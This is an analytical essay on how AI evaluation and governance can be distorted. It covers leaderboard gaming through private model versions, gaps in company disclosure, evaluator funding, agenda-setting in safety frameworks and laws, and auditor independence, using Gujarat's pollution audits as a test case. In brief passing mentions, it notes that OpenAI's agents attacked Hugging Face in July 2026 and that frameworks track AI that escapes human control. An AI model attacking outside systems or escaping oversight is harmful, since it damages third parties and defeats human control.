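In April 2025 Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, in an announcement quoted by Willison, but the version it released for download was different. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human judges, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The standard version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). On a separate index, Epoch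 AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its conference abstract that a company it does not name tested 27 private versions before the company's public entry took second place.

An evaluator who chose models from the leaderboard that week could therefore have given Maverick more attention than the public version deserved. Singh and colleagues did not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among its versions.

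### How much luck can add

A score based on votes contains some random error. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues put the typical size of this error (the standard error) at 347 ÷ √n points, where n is the number of votes. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points.

Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model. Each score has a 93.3 percent chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above the true level. The chance that all ten are is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50 percent, so half the time the best score is more than 1.5 standard errors too high. On average, the best of ten scores is 1.54 standard errors too high, and the best of 27 is 2.0 too high. With 3,000 votes per version, the company gains about 10 points by entering ten versions, or 13 by entering 27, without improving the model.

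In practice the versions usually differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 6.3, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21. The best of 27 versions will then score about 42 points above the average version. Luck accounts for 6.3² ÷ 21², or 9 percent, of that lead, and the rest is a real difference in how much voters like the answers.

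| Versions tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

The 20 points are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The study's estimates are also inconsistent. Testing 10 versions adds about 100 points according to its summary of findings, but testing 20 versions adds about 50 according to the main text and appendix.

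LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Its simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the researchers had confused luck with real differences between versions. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are fairly close. Singh and colleagues' approximate formula gives 18 points for 50 identical versions, and the exact calculation gives 14.

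The researchers also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

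LMArena's stronger argument is that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps them satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but the result is less useful to an overseer deciding which model might help with a cyberattack, because voters may prefer a version for its friendly tone.

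Testing also gives companies the users' questions, some of which recur. Of the questions Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different amounts of the site's data, including none. On a test built from the site's questions, the copy with the most data beat a rival model 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 23.5 percent for the copy with none. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena pointed out that the first test has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that a company could prepare for the leaderboard's questions, but not how far any company moved up the ranking that way.

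### The leaderboard's rules now

LMArena said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories and suspected only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be right, since LMArena promised after the study to state explicitly that everyone could test several versions.

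Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, now does so. A company can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and it receives the results privately. If it then releases the model, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that announces a score shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the entry if the released model differs. That rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

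The new votes reduce the gain from luck. If a model collects 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after it, and the score uses them all, the average gain from luck falls by half. But Arena sets no fixed limit on the number of versions and does not require companies to publish every private score. Singh and colleagues had recommended both a limit, which they suggested should be three versions at a time, and full publication. Without the private scores, readers cannot tell whether a published score is the best of two or the best of 27, much as doctors could not count the failed drug trials that companies left unpublished.

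### What companies leave blank

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Thirty-four questions concern the resources used to build a company's main model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests, and 36 concern its use and effects after release. Each question is worth one point, so disclosing how much water training used counts as much as naming the outsiders who tested the model.

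The average score in 2025 was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged and the researchers had made several stricter. The set of companies also changed, and only seven prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

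Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 points for resources, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. Most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well from memory, so an overseer might spend time on an ability the model does not have, or accept a good safety result that would not hold up on new questions.

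Some of the gaps seem to reflect a lack of effort. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores, further clarifications and corrections raised the average by nearly ten points.

### Who did the testing, and on what terms

Even a detailed system card may not explain how much access the testers had. A statement that outside experts found no serious danger means more if they tested the model for two months with its safeguards switched off than if they had three days with the public version.

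Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for this kind of information. They gave each report 0 for leaving a subject out, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it fully. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that admitted having no independent review could still score 2 on that subject.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
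| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Their access, time and computing power | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Only seven reports gave any details of the evaluators' access and resources. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for the people whose performance was compared with the AI's, rather than for the evaluators.

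Reports by METR and Britain's AI Security Institute also scored zero on selection and payment. One expert told the researchers that evaluators may lack time or think the technical details are enough. At least one later report was better, as METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack described its access, its payment and OpenAI's right to remove information.

The FrontierMath benchmark shows why readers need to know who paid for a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, released this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support only around that time, in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about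 OpenAI's support.

Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have pushed harder for openness. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch then explained publicly who owned the problems, and said it would withhold from OpenAI the solutions to a separate set of 50 problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the verbal agreement. But most readers of the December announcement did not know about the arrangement, so they could not take it into account.

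### Reasons for keeping quiet

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information. A full description of how a company protects its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could help someone steal them. Details of training data and methods could help competitors. Publishing the exact prompts and answers from a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

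Companies probably withhold much of the information about data and computing power to protect trade secrets. The risk of lawsuits is another reason to withhold information about data. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. IBM, which scored 95, shows that a company can disclose much more and stay in business, but IBM's models are not among the most capable, so it may have less to lose. Of the companies that declined to take part in the index, one said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said that its staff were too busy.

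Benchmark makers also have a good reason to keep test questions private, because companies could train their models on published ones and make the benchmark less useful. Esposito and Zhang distinguish this from secrecy about how a benchmark is run, which makes its results harder to trust. Epoch could have named its funder without revealing any of the problems.

Concerns about security, trade secrets and misuse do much less to explain why a company would not say how many versions it tested, how long outsiders had access, who paid those outsiders, or whether the company could edit their report. A company could also publish the percentage of test questions that appeared in its training data without publishing the data, though it would first have to measure the overlap.

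Most good reasons for secrecy are reasons to withhold material from the public. A company can still show that material to an overseer in confidence, as Anthropic did with METR.

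## Which AI risks get studied, tested and written into law

Even if an overseer sees every test a company has run, those tests cover only the risks that someone chose to test for. Political scientists use the term "agenda-setting" for influence over that choice.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz objected to how other scholars at the time measured power, which was by who won public disputes. They argued that a powerful group can also keep a dispute from arising, by limiting debate to questions that can't hurt it. One of their examples is a professor who decides to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing because he fears his colleagues will think him disloyal, so the minutes would show no disagreement.

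The power to keep a question off the agenda is hard to prove. A professor who stays silent, for example, may simply have no complaint, so a researcher who treats silence as evidence of power is making a claim that can't be disproved. Better evidence comes from finding a question that was on the agenda and came off it, or from comparing agendas that different people wrote. AI policy offers examples of both.

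### From company lists to laws

Many of the AI risks that companies test for come from their frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company names severe risks and says what it will do at each level of risk. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The company tests for the risks listed in its framework. For each one, it describes a model ability that would call for stronger safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff and outside evaluators then build tests for that ability, and the company publishes the results in the system card. The framework sets no level at which the company has to act on a risk that isn't listed.

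Laws now build on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table compares the risks listed in the two laws and the code with those in two companies' frameworks.

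| Risk | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight |
| AI that escapes human control | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
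| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate risk | No |
| Manipulation of people on a large scale | No (dropped) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | No | No | Companies must consider whether they qualify | No |

The lists agree most about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as one would expect if lawmakers had taken their list from the companies. Some experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried that announcements such as Anthropic's policy were setting the agenda for regulation.

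Governments and AI companies were listing similar risks at the same time. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 singled out models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or evading human control. It came a month after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and two months before OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies and officials may also have arrived at the same risks independently, since these are among the more plausible ways for AI to kill many people at once.

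Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU code listed it. The timing does not prove that the code was the reason, but it does not fit a simple account in which governments copy their lists of risks from companies.

A law's wording also affects which harms count. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's legislature first passed a bill with a threshold of 100 people, and later amendments brought the definition largely into line with California's. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice contributes to 60 deaths over a year, each involving a separate conversation. These deaths probably wouldn't count as a single incident, so a company could leave the risk out of its framework and still comply.

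Other laws may cover a harm that is missing from the table. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems and has rules for AI used in hiring and lending. But the people who test the most powerful models have less reason to look for a harm that isn't in the table.

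Human rights are the main example of a subject that received less weight as a list of risks was drafted. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the EU code, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Under the final code, companies must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they decide whether those risks are serious enough to assess in full.

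### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. It rated each from low to critical. A critical rating for persuasion meant a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's tests included comparing a model's arguments with ones people had written on an internet forum, and having one model try to talk another into giving it money.

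In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated and said it was revising its framework for evaluating them. The new version, dated 15 April, dropped persuasion. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached the medium level for persuasion. Under the old rules, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025), so a rise of one level would have blocked a release until OpenAI reduced the risk.

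OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new framework also set five conditions for tracking a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

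These conditions are reasonable for a document about catastrophes, but persuasion fits them badly. A model that shifts many people's opinions slightly over several years could do great harm without causing any single measurable event. OpenAI's other measures also work mostly after release. An investigation can find a group already using a model for propaganda, but a test before release could have shown that the model was unusually good at producing it.

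Some experts praised the new framework for its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, according to Fortune, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework's own list of changes was incomplete. An overseer who wants to know what a company has stopped tracking should therefore compare the two versions.

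This is good evidence that a company can take a risk off its own testing agenda, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI did so to avoid a higher rating. Manipulation also stayed on the agenda in Europe, where OpenAI committed to assessing it by signing the EU code three months after the change.

The cyber category shows that a risk's place on the list can affect how a model is developed. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then slowed the model's development, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Under the current framework, a persuasion test could not lead to such a decision.

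That August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to TNW, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

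Specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner than a central team would, which is a good argument for this arrangement. But the three areas OpenAI named are the same three its framework tracks. The first framework also included a process for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had listed yet. If every leader is responsible for a listed risk, it is less clear who would propose a new one. OpenAI may have given someone that job without announcing it.

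### What companies publish research about

Research can influence the agenda earlier, because evaluators can more easily test for a danger that somebody has already studied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, the researchers classed 1,178 as work on safety or reliability. They found that the companies' safety research increasingly concerned training and testing models before release, while their work on bias had declined.

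They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise in everyday use, such as "misinformation", "clinician" and "addictive". About 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. The table uses their counts, which credit each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
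|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and related behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Universities devoted nearly three times as large a share of their papers to misinformation and medicine as companies did. Companies devoted twice as large a share to errors as universities did, and they have a commercial reason to study errors, which make a product less useful. But the shares for persuasion and related behaviour were almost equal. If companies avoided that subject to protect their business, universities must have had a different reason for studying it so little, such as a lack of data on how people use the products.

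Strauss and colleagues' search excluded system cards, where OpenAI reported its persuasion tests. It also omits research that companies kept to themselves and any paper on persuasion that used none of its keywords. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and researchers' belief that the gravest danger is human extinction, but their counts are compatible with either cause.

Company research also attracts more attention. Google DeepMind's generative AI papers had 69,453 citations, more than the four most cited universities combined. Other researchers are therefore more likely to build on the subjects it chose, although a citation does not show that a regulator read the paper.

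### What experts and news reports can reveal

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts who had watched AI policy being made. The experts worked in government, universities and campaign groups or think tanks, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for the industry to influence policy, compared with 13 for direct advocacy and 10 for influence over academics.

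One researcher said that the focus on text and image generation lets uses in policing, surveillance and war go unexamined. When companies sell a model for such uses, they say the problem lies with the buyer. Others described workshops where companies told policymakers which harms mattered most. Companies also chose how to measure a problem, for instance by treating the variety of people in generated pictures as the main test of fairness. One interviewee compared debating technical details with a company to arguing with an army about its own statistics.

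These are the experts' perceptions. The interviewers showed them a list of possible kinds of influence before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before any of the laws in the table passed. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways in which companies influence regulation. Two people then read each of 100 news articles and marked every example, finding 249 in total. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate, or breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the articles.

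The 249 examples are better evidence of variety than of frequency, because the researchers looked for articles likely to contain them. They took 25 articles from a collection they had shared with one another because the articles concerned industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories, mostly from around three international AI summits, chosen partly because their headlines included company names or words such as "regulation" and "antitrust". Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the shared articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

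Deciding what counts as influence was also difficult. At first the two readers marked exactly the same kinds of influence in only 21 articles, and had none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion. The researchers say the study cannot show whether any of this conduct changed a rule. It also misses private meetings that no journalist heard about, where companies may have the most influence over an agenda.

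### When safety tests become an argument against laws

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work itself can steer regulation. As evidence, they cite what companies wrote about their own tests. Company safety frameworks describe the tests as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards. But in 2023 OpenAI told the American government that the science of measuring AI risks was still "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. The next year Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of this science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". It was commenting on SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that the governor later vetoed.

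A company can argue that its voluntary framework is adequate and that a binding law would be premature. More research on testing supports both positions, because it makes the framework look more scientific and shows how much remains to be learned.

Both claims can be true, because a test may be good enough for a policy that a company can revise next month but too unreliable for a legal threshold that takes years to change. Yew and Judge accept that the safety measures may work as intended. They quote public statements and have no internal documents, so they can show how companies used the argument but not why.

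Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was "critically important to AI innovation", and the final law exempts many open-source systems. Many other groups wanted the same exemption, so Google's request may have made little difference.

### What businesses told federal agencies

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found that companies give officials less evidence than others do, though one might expect them to give more if they controlled the agenda through expertise. They studied 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Language models helped them find and classify the sources that each comment cited.

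Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. They also adjusted for differences between organisations and between proposals. The table applies their ratios to a business comment of typical length, which cites about four.

| Who commented | Sources cited, compared with a business | Sources in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | 9.6 |
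| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| Businesses | – | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They also note that citing so little fits poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

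The result is strong evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which firms overwhelm an agency with research. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which concerns volume, because comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. In this model, doubling a comment's length is associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business could match a university by writing twice as much. Businesses can also leave detailed arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses themselves did.

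The comments can also tell us little about agenda-setting, because they were written after an agency had decided what to ask and after any private meeting that shaped the question. The researchers included only proposals and requests that led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. If an agency asked about a danger and then dropped the subject, perhaps because companies objected, the comments would not be in the study.

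### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse AI companies both of talking too much about catastrophe and of trying to keep governments from acting on it.

The first accusation is that companies stress catastrophe to draw attention away from harms they are causing now. Warning about a future biological weapon costs a company little today and makes its product sound powerful, while limiting a flattering chatbot or paying the writers whose books trained it would cost money immediately. Yew and Judge point out that when Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it reassured customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude". The lists in the table then direct the few evaluators towards weapons and loss of control. The companies' frameworks omit several of the most common complaints about AI, such as discrimination.

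This argument holds only if attention is limited, so that more for one danger means less for another. That is plausible for a small testing team, but none of these studies measured it. Governments have also made such choices themselves. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so some of the listed dangers are no longer distant.

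The second accusation is that companies work to keep catastrophic risks out of the law. SB 1047 dealt almost entirely with catastrophic harm, so a company that wanted lawmakers to focus on such harm had good reason to support it. OpenAI opposed it, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none.

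But companies differ, and some objections to a bill concern its details. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and endorsed SB 53 the following year. Andreessen Horowitz has openly doubted catastrophic risk, so it is not hiding a danger it privately believes in.

The accusations are compatible if a company wants to study catastrophic risks itself but does not want a law about them. Such a company can publish a framework, fund research on extreme risks and oppose a bill that would make the framework's tests compulsory. The public record of some companies fits this explanation, but it also fits a company that sincerely fears catastrophe and thinks a particular bill is badly written. Internal documents could help distinguish the two, as they did for Merck and Meta. The most useful would be earlier drafts of a framework,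 with the reasons staff gave for leaving a risk out.

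## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a field experiment and the coming AI audits

Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and a new Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire one every year from 2028. In both cases, each company hires its own auditor.

In most audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a conflict of interest. Suppose a company pays an auditor $1 million a year to check its safety practices. With a week left, the auditor could reread tests that the company has already summarised, or ask for the logs of internal AI agents that the company has not mentioned. Asking for the logs might lead to a better report, but the auditor might lose next year's contract if a competitor is known to be less curious.

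The effect of letting firms choose and pay their auditors is hard to measure because outsiders usually see the auditor's report but not the facts behind it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured both for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Audits that cost less than the work

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to get a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study, most of them textile factories, each hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure a fixed list of air and water pollutants, and send their report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

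The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

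### A new system for half the plants

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 of the plants at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
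- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to a random 20 percent of the sites and measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that this might happen.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

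Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The table compares the two sets of readings for all pollutants. The figures for the new system are approximate because they combine several of the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
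| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance.

Under the old system, many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 73 percent of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7 percent above it. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just below the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

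The audits' format was fixed, so plants had little need to influence what the auditors were supposed to examine. But false reports could still influence which of the roughly 20,000 plants it monitored the regulator chose to visit. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre at a plant where the limit was 150, the regulator had no obvious reason to visit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

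### Cleaner factories, but only the dirtiest

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, leaving out those that were also in a separate experiment with extra inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

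The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Plants slightly over the limit probably did not cut pollution because the regulator rarely punished small violations, even when it knew about them. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70 percent of the time. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

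The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants also had high readings for other pollutants and a history of violations.

They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but the calculation depends on strong assumptions about how much harm pollution does.

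### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show which change made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. There were too few plants to test each one separately. The study is therefore not proof that random assignment alone, or a central pool alone, makes auditors honest.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-measurement. Without re-measurement, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a payment from the plant. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the laboratory tests has a reason to invent the results.

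The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign who could earn it, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after the colleges checked one of their plants.

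The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Plants in both groups also knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment for the day. An honest auditor would then have reported an accurate but unusually low reading.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four parts are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement, but President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Duball reported in *White House,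 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force set the ones listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

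The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. A company that meets that deadline will also hire its auditor at least a month before the company's own minimum standards are due. If the auditor then checks the company against those standards, the company will have written the criteria for its audit as well as chosen the auditor.

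In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a route to self-regulation but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Desai (2026) raised one of them in *Schellman CEO*: "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but Gujarat's old system shows why the question matters.

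### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's new frontier AI law, SB 315, requires audits. The state House passed it by 110 votes to none in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and the governor signed it in July. California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires an audit, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Campaigners had wanted audits in those laws too, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

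The Illinois law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill also barred any financial interest between developer and auditor beyond the audit fee, which could not depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the version before signature).

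The table compares these terms with the Gujarat experiment.

| | Gujarat's new system | White House deadlines | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | Not stated | The company |
| What the auditor examines | A fixed list of pollutants | Not stated | Whether the company complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks |
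| Who sees the report | The plant and the regulator | Not stated | State officials, and the public in redacted form |

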